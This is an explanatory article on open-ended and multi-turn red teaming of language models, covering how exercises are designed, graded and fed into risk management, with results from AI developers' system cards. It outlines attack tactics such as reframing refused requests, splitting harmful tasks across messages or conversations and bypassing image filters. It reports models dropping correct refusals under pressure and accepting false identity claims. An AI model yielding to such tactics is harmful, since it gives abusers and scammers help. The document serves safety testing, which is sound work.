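# Open-ended red teaming of language models: how it is done, which harms it covers and how its findings enter risk analysis

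## What open-ended red teaming is and where it fits in risk management

Red teaming is testing a system by acting as an adversary or a careless user would, to find ways it causes harm. Testers mostly red-team a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, by talking to it. They ask for things it should refuse, lie about who they are, drop a subject and come back to it twenty messages later, and write down what goes wrong. Testing over several exchanges is called multi-turn. Red teaming is open-ended when the testers choose for themselves what to look for, so that they can find risks nobody had listed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as aiming at unforeseen risks "by not restricting exploration to predefined risks".

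Many exercises called red teaming are not open-ended. Some work through a fixed list of harms, and others only test whether a filter can be bypassed. The confusion comes partly from the history of red teaming.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the name to Kriegsspiel, a board game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) dates the practice to the 1960s, when US military teams played the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations. Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to attack classified systems. Sandia National Laboratories' *Keep telling yourself* reported that over two years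 the laboratory's red team had broken into, or devised a successful mock attack on, all 35 information systems it tried. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) that the department had several types of red team and that its record of using them was "mixed at best". The term therefore already covered different activities before AI developers adopted it.

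A security red team can usually tell whether it has succeeded, because it either gets into the network or doesn't. Microsoft's AI red team started close to that tradition. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team was founded in 2018 and focused early on conventional security flaws and on tricking older machine-learning models into misclassifying inputs.

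Language models made red teaming much more open-ended, because anyone who can type can attack one and there is no limit to what they can type. Developers can predict that a better model will be better at guessing the next word, but Verma and colleagues point out that this doesn't tell them which abilities will emerge. A model can also do harm without an attacker, for instance by inventing a legal precedent for someone who asked in good faith. A novelist might welcome invented material, so testers have to judge the setting as well as the words, which takes people who aren't hackers. *What is Red Teaming?*, a 2023 paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022 and that the 41 it chose included specialists in law, education, healthcare and nuclear risk.

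### Three activities under one name

In an open-ended search, the testers decide where to look. Microsoft ran one after it learned of GPT-4 in October 2022. More than 20 of its specialists in law, policy, security and engineering tried to find as many risks and failures as they could in the model before Microsoft had added any protections of its own.

Scoped testing covers harms and scenarios chosen in advance. Anthropic used this approach for biological weapons in 2023. It worked with experts to define how a model might help an attacker, and the experts then spent more than 150 hours checking whether Anthropic's model did so.

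A stress test of safeguards starts from a harm the developer already takes seriously and a defence it already has. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access limits that should stop a model from causing harm, and the testers try to get past them. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a category of inputs that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

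To illustrate the differences, suppose a company is about to release Marlow, a chat assistant that remembers its earlier conversations with each user. The company's safety framework, a published policy on how the company identifies, assesses and limits severe risks, covers weapons, cyberattack and fraud.

For the open-ended search, fifteen people are asked to use Marlow however they like for two weeks and report what worries them. One of them plays a recent widower who chats with it every evening. By the second week Marlow, which has stored his complaints about his daughter, is agreeing that he's better off not calling her. Nobody at the company had thought about emotional dependence. The tester's report describes one case, so it doesn't show how often the same thing would happen to real users.

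For the scoped test, the company picks fraud as a harm area, a category of harm used to organise tests, and writes 300 scenarios. It finds 12 violations (4%), which are replies that break its policy. It also counts over-refusals, such as Marlow declining to help a bank clerk write a warning to customers about scams. The company can run the same scenarios on the next version of Marlow and compare the results. These results will never include the widower's case, because none of the scenarios covers it.

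For the stress test, the company tells its testers that Marlow has a filter against letters impersonating a bank and gives them a week to get past it. They report how many ways past it they found and how long each took. They don't assess whether fake bank letters deserve this attention, because the company decided that when it built the filter.

The three also differ in how much can be concluded when they find nothing. Finding no violations in 300 scenarios would be fairly solid evidence about those scenarios and similar ones. If the fifteen explorers found nothing in two weeks, the result would be far harder to interpret, because Marlow may be harmless or the testers may have been short of time or ideas.

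Real exercises mix the activities. Microsoft's next round, on the Bing chatbot it built with GPT-4, was targeted. More than 50 specialists worked in weekly sprints from the earlier round's list of risks, and they still found new ones. How open-ended the testing is depends largely on the instructions. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI often gives exploratory testers open instructions and lets them test as they choose, while structured testing may come with set domains, threat models and a required format for the findings. They add that the software also matters, because a ChatGPT-style window suits exploration, whereas a data-labelling tool directs people to particular tasks.

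### What an open-ended search can discover

A search like this can turn up a new risk domain, meaning a broad field of possible harm that the developer was not tracking. Emotional dependence would be one for Marlow's makers. The nearest published example from Ahmad and colleagues concerns GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that holds spoken conversations. Red teaming found instances where the model answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, which nobody had intended. Ahmad and colleagues class this as a novel risk. Whether it is a whole new domain is arguable and depends on whose list of risks it is compared with. People already worried about criminals cloning voices, but it was a surprise that a model did it unasked.

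The search can also find a new route to harm inside a domain that the developer already tracks. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A model that can read very long inputs might help with biological weapons by using material it is given during the conversation, even if the developer had assumed it could only draw on what it learned in training. Keeping dangerous papers out of the training data would then close only one of two routes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses scoring criteria from the French non-profit SaferAI, under which a search earns credit if it could find either a new domain or a new route. New routes are probably easier to overlook, since the domain is already marked as covered.

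### The steps of risk management

Neither discovery is useful if it stays in a tester's notes. The next step is risk management, the process an organisation uses to identify what could go wrong and keep the danger within limits it has set. Campos and colleagues borrow from aviation and nuclear power and divide this process into four parts.

Risk management begins with risk identification, which international standards define as the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks" (quoted in Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Campos and colleagues want developers to collect known risks from the literature, use open-ended red teaming to look for unknown ones, and then model how each could lead to harm.

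In analysis and evaluation, the organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate and estimates whether it is above or below that level. US aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, but AI has no such figure. Campos and colleagues propose paired thresholds instead. If a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous ability, its protections must reach a matching level, and development stops if they can't.

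Treatment means choosing protections and putting them in place. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the word "mitigation", because "treatment" in the general standards also covers passing a risk to someone else or accepting it, neither of which makes anyone safer. Governance means settling who makes decisions, who owns each risk and who checks their work.

Campos and colleagues argue that developers can do most risk management before the final training run, partly to avoid the commercial pressure that builds as a release date approaches. Open-ended red teaming can't be done that early because it needs the model itself. It therefore happens during training and in the weeks before release, when that pressure makes unexpected findings least welcome.

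### Threat models and risk registers

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a model could lead to a harm, with the likelihood and severity where known. In an example with made-up numbers, 1,000 people a year try to use Marlow to defraud someone, and it gives usable help in 2% of cases. One in ten of the people it helps could not have committed the fraud without it, and each of those frauds costs a victim £5,000. The expected extra loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × £5,000, or £10,000 a year. The "one in ten" accounts for uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm beyond what other tools already allow.

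Suppose an open-ended tester notices that Marlow's memory keeps details about a target from one week to the next. The company then decides that half of the people Marlow helps, rather than a tenth, would have failed without it, which raises the estimate to £50,000. Here, a new route to harm has changed one number in an existing threat model. The widower's case changes none of these numbers, so someone has to write a separate threat model for it.

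Real estimates are much less certain than this, and Campos and colleagues admit that it is hard to quantify how a model's abilities translate into risk with current methods. Writing out the steps is still useful without good figures because it shows which assumption a finding contradicts.

The company should record such changes in its risk register, a maintained list of identified risks with an owner and planned action for each. Campos and colleagues would add the level of risk before and after safeguards, and the measurements the company is monitoring. Ziosi and colleagues also want a record of how the organisation identified its risks, what assumptions it made, and what it changed from one version to the next. An auditor could use such a register to check whether Marlow's fortnight of testing had changed anything.

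Many AI developers use "threat modelling" to mean mapping the pathways to harm, but the term has an older meaning in computer security. Verma and colleagues use "threat model" for the weaknesses under test together with what an attacker knows and can do. Such a threat model might specify that the attacker can type prompts but can't touch the training data, without saying who could be harmed. The European Commission released its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls the mapping of pathways to harm "risk modelling" because, according to its glossary, "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

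### One tool among several

On 12 September 2023, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held an online workshop on red teaming to inform the UK government's thinking before its AI Safety Summit that November. According to the summary of the discussion, *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023), the AI community was using the term "red teaming" loosely and needed a shared vocabulary first. The summary also describes red teaming as one tool for managing risk, not a form of governance in itself, and concludes that any legal mandate should focus on the whole risk management process rather than on red teaming alone.

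The workshop also concluded that red teaming is useful for known and medium-term risks but limited for unknown or chronic ones. This is a problem for open-ended red teaming in particular, because unknown risks are exactly what Campos and colleagues want it to find. The workshop collected opinions about red teaming in general and tested nothing, so its conclusion hardly settles the matter. Its doubt about chronic harms is plausible, though. The problem in Marlow's widower case was found only because one tester played the role every evening for two weeks, and even he would have missed a dependence that took a year to form.

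Usage has not settled since. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, put harmful outputs, "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" and misuse into a single definition, broad enough to cover all three activities. Two years later, Majumdar and colleagues still found no consensus on the scope or structure of AI red teaming, or on how to assess it. They complained that an exercise meant to challenge the assumptions behind a whole plan had been reduced to looking for flaws in finished models. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) said the term had "taken on a life of its own". As a result, a system card, the report a developer publishes on how it tested a model before release, can state that experts red-teamed the model without making clear what they were asked to do. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described a practice that still tended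 to cover narrow areas of risk: harms that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about, or that have already caused public controversy.

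## How a multi-turn exercise is run, from brief to report

Ahmad and colleagues divide an OpenAI exercise with outside testers into four steps. The company picks testers to suit its goals and decides which version of the model they will use. It gives them an interface, instructions and a format for their notes, then turns what they send back into findings and repeatable tests. Most of these choices trade realism against cost or the ability to compare one model with the next.

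### Setting the purpose

Before testing starts, the company must decide what it wants to learn. Ahmad and colleagues suggest listing the open questions about the model and the threat models that testers should keep in mind. Ideally, each area of testing then gets a starting hypothesis, built from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For Marlow, the invented chat assistant, one hypothesis might be that a lonely user comes to rely on it because it remembers him. This gives a tester much more to work with than an instruction to "check emotional risks."

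Staff inside the company usually set the first priorities, since they have seen the early test results and know which abilities they expected to improve. That's sensible, but it lets the company's blind spots shape the exercise, so Ahmad and colleagues want outside experts to sharpen or widen the list. Their sample list covers sixteen areas, including law, privacy, cybersecurity and persuasion. One of its questions is whether a model has become more willing to form emotional attachments, which would have pointed Marlow's makers towards the widower. The list is only an illustration, and testers are supposed to help shape it, but it has no entry for child safety or fraud, so a company that copied it unchanged would begin with two large gaps.

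A wide purpose costs depth. Fifteen testers spread over sixteen areas leaves less than one person for each.

### Choosing the version and the access

A model keeps changing in the weeks before release, so it matters which version the testers use. An early version without safeguards lets them see what the model can do before it is trained to refuse, which Ahmad and colleagues consider useful for open-ended discovery. But the next version may make the results obsolete, and an early version may give worse or less typical answers than the finished product.

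Testing a model with safeguards shows what still gets through, but it is a poor guide to the model's underlying ability, because a tester who gets only refusals can't tell whether the model could have done the harmful task. Some companies keep versions with and without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, the company has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards but ran the published tests on the finished model unless otherwise stated.

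The company also chooses how testers reach the model. The application programming interface (API), which connects developers' own software directly to the model, lets testers send thousands of prompts automatically. A consumer app is slower to test but closer to what most people use, and it usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation. Ahmad and colleagues also describe feedback platforms that show several answers to the same prompt side by side.

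Testers with the wrong kind of access can miss a problem completely. If Marlow's testers used an API that started every conversation afresh, they would never find the widower's case, because it depended on Marlow's memory. Testing the model alone can also exaggerate a problem. OpenAI enforces some of its policies by monitoring use and acting against accounts, and testers can't see either measure in a single exchange with the model.

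### Recruiting the testers

OpenAI has chosen different testers for different products. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misleading pictures and biased representation. Ahmad and colleagues suggest also varying testers' age, gender, education, location and language. Developers can recruit testers individually or through university groups, specialist firms and public contests with prizes.

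Employees can start sooner and see confidential material. Outsiders bring knowledge that the company lacks, and involving them reduces real or apparent conflicts of interest. But it also creates a less obvious conflict, since a researcher or entrepreneur who tests an unreleased model gets a head start on rivals.

Testers with enough expertise are becoming harder to hire because, as models improve, they need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous or just sounds impressive. They may also need longer to get a harmful answer. Anthropic reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 100 hours attacking the cybersecurity safeguards of Opus 5 on a single set of example tasks. Ahmad and colleagues concede that organisations with less money may be unable to use their form of red teaming at scale.

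### Writing the brief

A brief normally describes the model's known abilities and limits, the existing safeguards, the priority areas, and how to use the interface and write up results. Each item saves testers time but also influences what they test. For example, someone who has just read about a fraud filter will probably test that filter first.

For an open-ended test of Marlow, the brief might ask each tester to talk to it as a person living alone would, on at least five evenings, without trying to get around any filter. When something seems wrong, the tester should carry on for a few more messages to see where it leads. They should then write down what was worrying before checking whether any company policy covers it, so that the policy doesn't limit what they notice.

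Testers also need to know from the brief where the law restricts them, which matters most in child safety, and how to handle any dangerous material they get. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a newly discovered jailbreak is hazardous because anyone who learns of it can use it. They recommend strict control over who sees such results and how the company discloses them.

### Why the conversations run over many turns

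Opus 5 harmlessly answered every harmful child safety request sent as a single message through the API. In multi-turn tests, also through the API, it behaved appropriately in 86% of conversations. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reports harmless answers to 99.28% of single messages and appropriate behavior in 69% of conversations.

Part of this gap arises because one bad reply fails a whole conversation. A model that gets 99.28% of replies right would get ten in a row right only about 93% of the time (0.9928^10), which is still far above 69%. The two tests also use different material and grading, so length alone doesn't explain the rest of the gap, but the conversations are clearly harder.

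One difficulty is that intent can emerge gradually. A simulated user asked Opus 5 to research the tactics of people who groom children. The model assumed the request was well meant and gave detailed findings, presented as prevention and awareness. It refused once later messages made bad intent apparent, but the user already had the earlier answer. Refusing at the outset would have denied help to a teacher or a worried parent who asked the same thing. Anthropic wanted the model to answer in less detail while the purpose remained unclear.

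A user can also respond to a refusal by describing the same request differently. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test in which the user wanted software to infer people's religion and ideology from their social media activity, and called this first threat assessment and then market analysis. Opus 4.8 refused both versions, replying to the second that "a new label on the same artifact isn't a new request". It did worse in a conversation with an adult who wanted to exchange private messages with a minor. The model warned against hiding this from the parents. The user then claimed to be the parent, and the model accepted this without checking it against the earlier messages. In a few conversations about covert influence campaigns, the model took back a correct refusal under pressure and described its own caution as excessive. A single-message test can't reveal this last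 failure because there is no earlier refusal to take back.

Sometimes each reply in a conversation looks acceptable, but together the replies are harmful. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Mythos 5 for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, each posed as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what its earlier answers had already supplied. In tests on violent extremism, it also rejected attempts to "start fresh" halfway through the conversation.

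Real users can start fresh by opening a new conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) includes a similar case. Trajectory Labs' testers broke cyberattack tasks into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Testing within one conversation, however long, won't find this kind of attack.

### Who plays the user

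A human tester can follow a hunch, notice an odd phrase and change direction, but this takes hours, and the same tester won't have the same conversation twice. Replaying a saved conversation on a new model makes the test only partly repeatable. After the first message, each of the tester's messages was a response to the old model's last reply, and it may make no sense if the new model replies differently.

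Anthropic's 2026 cards describe a compromise. The company's policy experts write a specification of the user's persona, objectives and tactics. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the tests of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, then writes the user's messages to fit that specification, and the model under test replies. The wording can change from one run to the next while the scenario stays the same. This makes it scoped testing, because the experts have already chosen the harm. (Whether an AI system can also choose where to look is a separate matter.)

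These multi-turn tests cover harm areas including child safety, suicide and self-harm, elections, influence operations, violent extremism, biological weapons, and tracking and surveillance. For elections, Anthropic wrote twelve scenarios and ran each ten times with different personas and conversation lengths, making 120 conversations. The newer influence operations suite, which Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1, has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. For disordered eating, experts read the multi-turn conversations and describe what they see without scoring them.

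The results depend on how good the simulated user is. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.6 in this role and found the new attempts "noticeably more sophisticated, technically detailed, and persuasive". It also changed the grading model at the same time. A worse score after May 2026 may therefore reflect only a harder test.

### Protecting the people who do it

Human testers have to think like abusers and fraudsters, then read the model's replies. Ahmad and colleagues list lower productivity and psychological harm among the possible effects, with particular concern for members of marginalised groups. A tester may have to write, in character, the kind of abuse she has received in real life. Multi-turn work is probably worse than pasting in single prompts, because she has to stay in the role and keep thinking of what an abuser would write next.

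Recommendations for protecting testers include mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Consent means little if testers learn the topics only after accepting the job, so Marlow's makers would need to name the topics beforehand and let people drop one without losing pay. They could also cap the hours anyone spends on the worst material.

Anthropic hires some of its testers through data-work platforms and writes wellness standards into its contracts with them. Its card doesn't list the standards, so outsiders can't easily judge how much protection they give.

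Simulated users take over much of the unpleasant writing, and Ahmad and colleagues expect automation to reduce the time people spend reviewing such content. Some of the burden will remain, because Anthropic's policy experts still read the transcripts and someone has to invent the abuser's persona and tactics.

### Recording what happened

OpenAI usually asks its testers for either the prompt and reply or the whole conversation, along with the category of harm, a risk level, and notes on how they chose that level. The level may be low, medium or high, or a point on a numbered scale. Ahmad and colleagues expect these formats to need changing as conversations get longer and models start to use other tools.

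The record of a multi-turn finding should include the model version, system prompt and settings so that somebody else can recreate the conditions. Some models can reason privately before they answer, for example, and users may be able to turn this off. Anthropic's API scores for Opus 5 combine results with reasoning on and off, whereas Fable 5.1 always reasons first. For Marlow, the tester would also have to save its stored memories. Without them, the record of the twelfth evening would show the assistant being rude about somebody's daughter but not what led to it.

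A report form with fixed categories makes results quick to sort and compare, but it discourages testers from reporting concerns that fit none of them. The form for an open-ended exercise therefore needs at least one large free-text field.

### Grading

A grader needs to score the request and the response separately, because refusing is right when the request is harmful and over-refusal when it is legitimate. A single "safety" score would give full marks to a model that refused everything. Anthropic therefore keeps separate sets of harmful and benign requests. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of the benign single messages through the API and 0.47% in the consumer app. Anthropic reports 0% and 0.34% for Fable 5.1. These rates are low, but they come from single messages, so they don't measure how often a model starts refusing partway through a benign conversation.

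For a multi-turn test, Anthropic reports the appropriate response rate, which is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Because each harm area has its own rubric, or set of marking rules, a model that scores 90% on elections and 60% on self-harm doesn't necessarily handle self-harm conversations worse.

#### A romance scam, marked turn by turn

One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, starts with ordinary dating advice and moves towards inventing professional credentials that would make a victim trust a scammer.

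The first request was for help with a dating profile, and Opus 4.7 helped. A grader should mark the request as legitimate and the response as appropriate, even though the user later turned out to be a scammer. Nothing in the first message showed this, so refusing would have been over-refusal.

The user then asked for help with a fabricated identity, and Opus 4.7 refused through three reframings. On the third attempt, it described how the user's requests had moved from self-presentation to "help me build a fake job that can't be questioned". Here the requests are harmful and the refusals are right. Anthropic doesn't publish a score for this conversation, but under its rule the whole exchange should count as a single appropriate conversation.

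If Opus 4.7 had instead complied on the third attempt, the conversation would have failed, despite the good replies before it. If it had refused to invent an employer but suggested a vague job that nobody could check, the grade would have depended on the rubric. Anthropic counts partial help as harmful in its new tests on influence operations, but other rubrics might be more lenient.

A model can recognise the danger and still fail the test. In an extremism test presented as creative writing, Opus 4.7 pointed out the escalation early but kept writing scenes about the emotional side of recruitment, with disclaimers worked into the story. Anthropic attributes both results to the model's tendency to give a lot of weight to how the current message was framed. This helped when the user was transparent about the escalation and hurt when the new framing was plausible.

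#### Severity and repeatability

A pass-or-fail result doesn't record how serious a failure was. For jailbreaks in cybersecurity, Anthropic considers how much the technique adds to what attackers could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The same questions are useful in a scam test. A fake biography that any fraudster could write in ten minutes is less serious than a method that gets the model to run the whole deception.

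Graders can also be strict on purpose to catch more kinds of failure, as Anthropic is in its single-message tests. It flagged many replies for including practical detail, even though they discouraged drug use. Fable 5.1's failure rate, a little over 5% through the API, therefore mixes serious failures with well-meant advice that gave too much detail.

Models don't answer the same way each time, so testers need to repeat any test that produces a finding. If Marlow discourages a call to the daughter in one run out of ten, that is still a finding, but a company with a million users would want to know whether the true rate is 10% or 0.1%. Ten runs are too few to determine this, though they can show that the first result wasn't a complete fluke.

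#### When graders disagree

Simple agreement rates overstate how well graders agree, because most conversations are fine. Say two people each mark 10 of Marlow's 100 conversations as violations, and five of these are the same conversations. They agree on 90 out of 100, but two people who each picked ten at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes the agreement expected by chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each grader marked only half of the violations the other marked. The company should have them discuss the disputed cases and rewrite the rubric where it was ambiguous.

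Using a model as the grader makes marking cheap and more uniform, but the grader can repeat the same mistake across many answers. When Anthropic changed the grader for its single-message tests from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, it found that the old grader had tended to push scores to the ends of the scale, so some moderate violations may have passed as harmless. Having Sonnet 4 mark the same answers again would not have revealed this.

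### What Anthropic's multi-turn tests found

The figures below are appropriate response rates, with Anthropic's margins of error. "App" means the model was tested with the consumer app's system prompt. Neither setting includes the live filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for real users.

| Harm area | Opus 5, API | Opus 5, app | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
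| Suicide and self-harm | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Elections | 91% (± 4) | 91% (± 5) | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The same model can look quite safe or rather worrying depending on whether it is tested with the app's instructions. These instructions improve Fable 5.1's score by 34 points on self-harm and 16 on child safety, but make no clear difference on elections.

One likely reason is that Anthropic wrote some of these instructions in response to its own test results. Before releasing Opus 5, it told the model in the app to keep replies about self-harm concise, avoid naming methods, and refer people to health professionals, to address weaknesses its experts had just found. That's a good use of red teaming, but the app's score may partly measure how well the instructions fit the known test cases, and users whose conversations look different could see less improvement.

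Models do not always do better in an app than through the API. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% on child safety through the API and 84% in the app. The API figures also matter because other companies build products on the bare model, with or without instructions of their own. Anthropic encourages these companies to add comparable safeguards.

Comparisons between models need more care. Fable 5.1's 60% on self-harm, against Opus 5's 69%, is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is worse, because the difference is well within the 14-point margin that about 50 conversations would produce. The margins probably also understate the uncertainty. The 120 election conversations come from only twelve scenarios, so they are much better evidence about those twelve than about elections in general.

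The tests also change. Opus 4.8's self-harm score in the app rose from 78% in the May card to 85% in the July card, although the model was already finished. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations. A bigger change is easier to believe. Anthropic reports that on the election conversations, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, scored 98% in the app and 99% through the API, compared with 87% and 93% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5.

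The experts' comments are often more useful than the scores because a developer can act on them. The experts noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. They also found that Opus 5's refusals could be too detailed. When it declined to help with fake social media accounts, it occasionally explained so much that the user could work out how platforms detect them.

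### Sorting the findings and writing the report

Ahmad and colleagues describe the sorting as a series of questions. Does an existing policy cover the example? If so, did the model violate it? If no policy covers it, should the company write a new one or change how it wants the model to behave? No existing policy covers the case of Marlow's widower. A busy reviewer could easily close it as "no violation", which would be accurate but would leave the last question unanswered.

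Reviewers also have to check whether a reported success is real. Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic examined the transcripts and found that in one case the model had found and patched a flaw, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split up the task. Six of those produced no working attack, and four did, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. It is debatable whether these four count as failures of Fable 5.1. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided, but it is judging its own product.

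The company can then turn some findings into repeatable tests, which lets it reuse work from the original exercise on later models. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its human testers, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used GPT-4 again to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote them. This works best for single prompts. To test for a problem that developed over a two-week conversation, someone has to write a specification for a simulated user and guess which parts of the conversation mattered.

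Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer could include in its public report the versions it tested, the test dates, the categories covered, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced its decisions. Dates matter because products change after release, and a risk that testers rated as minor in one version may not be minor in the next. Anthropic's cards are quite detailed by this standard, though they give more detail about the simulated users than about the experts who designed them.

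System cards are weaker on what result would have changed the company's decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews system cards at length, raised this about the biological weapons tests of Anthropic's November models. He agreed that the new model hadn't crossed the company's higher threshold but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have done so. Ahmad and colleagues likewise call for thresholds specified by somebody outside the company. Anthropic gives no pass mark for its multi-turn scores either, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 60% on self-harm came close to delaying the release of Fable 5.1.

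## The case for free exploration by people

Every score in Anthropic's cards comes from a scenario that somebody thought of first. People who favour free exploration argue that nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't imagined, so developers need to let skilled and varied people explore a model freely and report what worries them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models. Benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm", but a model with a new ability, such as unusual persuasiveness, may do harm that nobody has defined yet.

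### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and unusually well-documented study at Anthropic. The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks. They told workers to "make the AI behave badly" and listed a few example topics, but otherwise left them to their own ideas. They deliberately didn't define "harmful".

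Most conversations lasted one to four exchanges. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used the workers' choices to train a second model that scored how harmless a reply was. The researchers used the score of the least harmless reply in each conversation as another measure of the attack.

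Workers didn't know which of four types of model they were attacking. The plain model was given one example of a conversation, and the prompted model was given 14 examples of an assistant being helpful, honest and harmless. The third wrote 16 replies each time and showed only the two that the scoring model ranked least harmful, a method called rejection sampling. Anthropic had used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train the fourth to produce replies that the scoring model rated highly. Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

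The models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, although Ganguli and colleagues suspected that their answers were often evasive. Among the models trained on feedback, larger ones were harder to attack by the scoring model's ratings, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

The result that best supports free exploration is that the prompted model did no better than the plain one against people who could choose their own approach. In earlier work with a fixed set of prompts, Anthropic had found that the 14 examples made a model noticeably less toxic. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than a person who keeps trying. They didn't test that explanation, and the earlier work measured toxicity, which is a narrower target than "behave badly".

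#### What the attacks had in common

To see what the workers had tried, the researchers plotted the transcripts so that similar conversations lay close together, then labelled the clusters by hand. Many of the clusters were predictable, such as requests for discriminatory or offensive remarks. Some small ones surprised the researchers, including one about animal abuse and one of subtle attempts to get misinformation. Another 916 attacks sought personal information, and in some of these the model made up the addresses it gave.

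Reviewers also tagged 1,000 of the conversations, choosing from 20 topics. "Other" was a common tag, even though the researchers had drawn up the list partly by reading the hundred most harmful conversations in the same data. Even a list written after the conversations were collected had gaps.

Raters agreed much less on which attacks had worked. Three reviewers rated each sampled conversation again, and Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement using Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Agreement was 0.32 on the five-point scale with the original attacker's rating included. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also dropped the attacker's rating. They described this level of agreement as "poor to fair".

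#### What the crowd missed

About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some saved time with a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which made sense because Mechanical Turk paid them per set of five conversations. Nobody asked for malicious code, though Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a type of role-play attack that doesn't appear in the workers' data.

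The researchers chose not to mention code in the instructions because they wanted to encourage creativity. They admitted that they didn't know the right balance between guidance and creativity.

### Specialists at Microsoft and Meta

Another limit of using crowdworkers was that they probably couldn't tell whether a model's bomb-making instructions would work. Microsoft used specialists from the start in its open-ended red teaming of the raw GPT-4 model, which began in late 2022. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft also gave a few national security experts access to the model and interviewed them to better understand national security risks.

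During the later weekly sprints on Bing chat, testers passed their results to the teams responsible for measuring and reducing risks. Individual examples became starting points for much larger test sets, and new risks changed which work came first. Microsoft concluded that it needed to test both the raw model and the product, because many risks depended on how people would use it. The published account doesn't name the new risks, so outsiders can't tell whether the sprints found a new kind of harm or more cases of familiar ones.

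Meta's programme for Llama 2, a model it released in 2023, was larger and less open-ended. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and people from outside firms. Their expertise ranged from election fraud and civil rights to creative writing. Meta gave everyone definitions of its risk categories and a few examples, then put each person in a subteam that focused on one category or one style of attack. After each conversation, the tester recorded the risk areas involved and rated the degree of risk on a five-point scale.

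Meta also measured how often its testers found a prompt that produced a violation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour over several rounds of testing and retraining, so the average time to find one rose from about 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours. On average, each new version rejected 90% of the prompts that had produced violations in earlier exercises.

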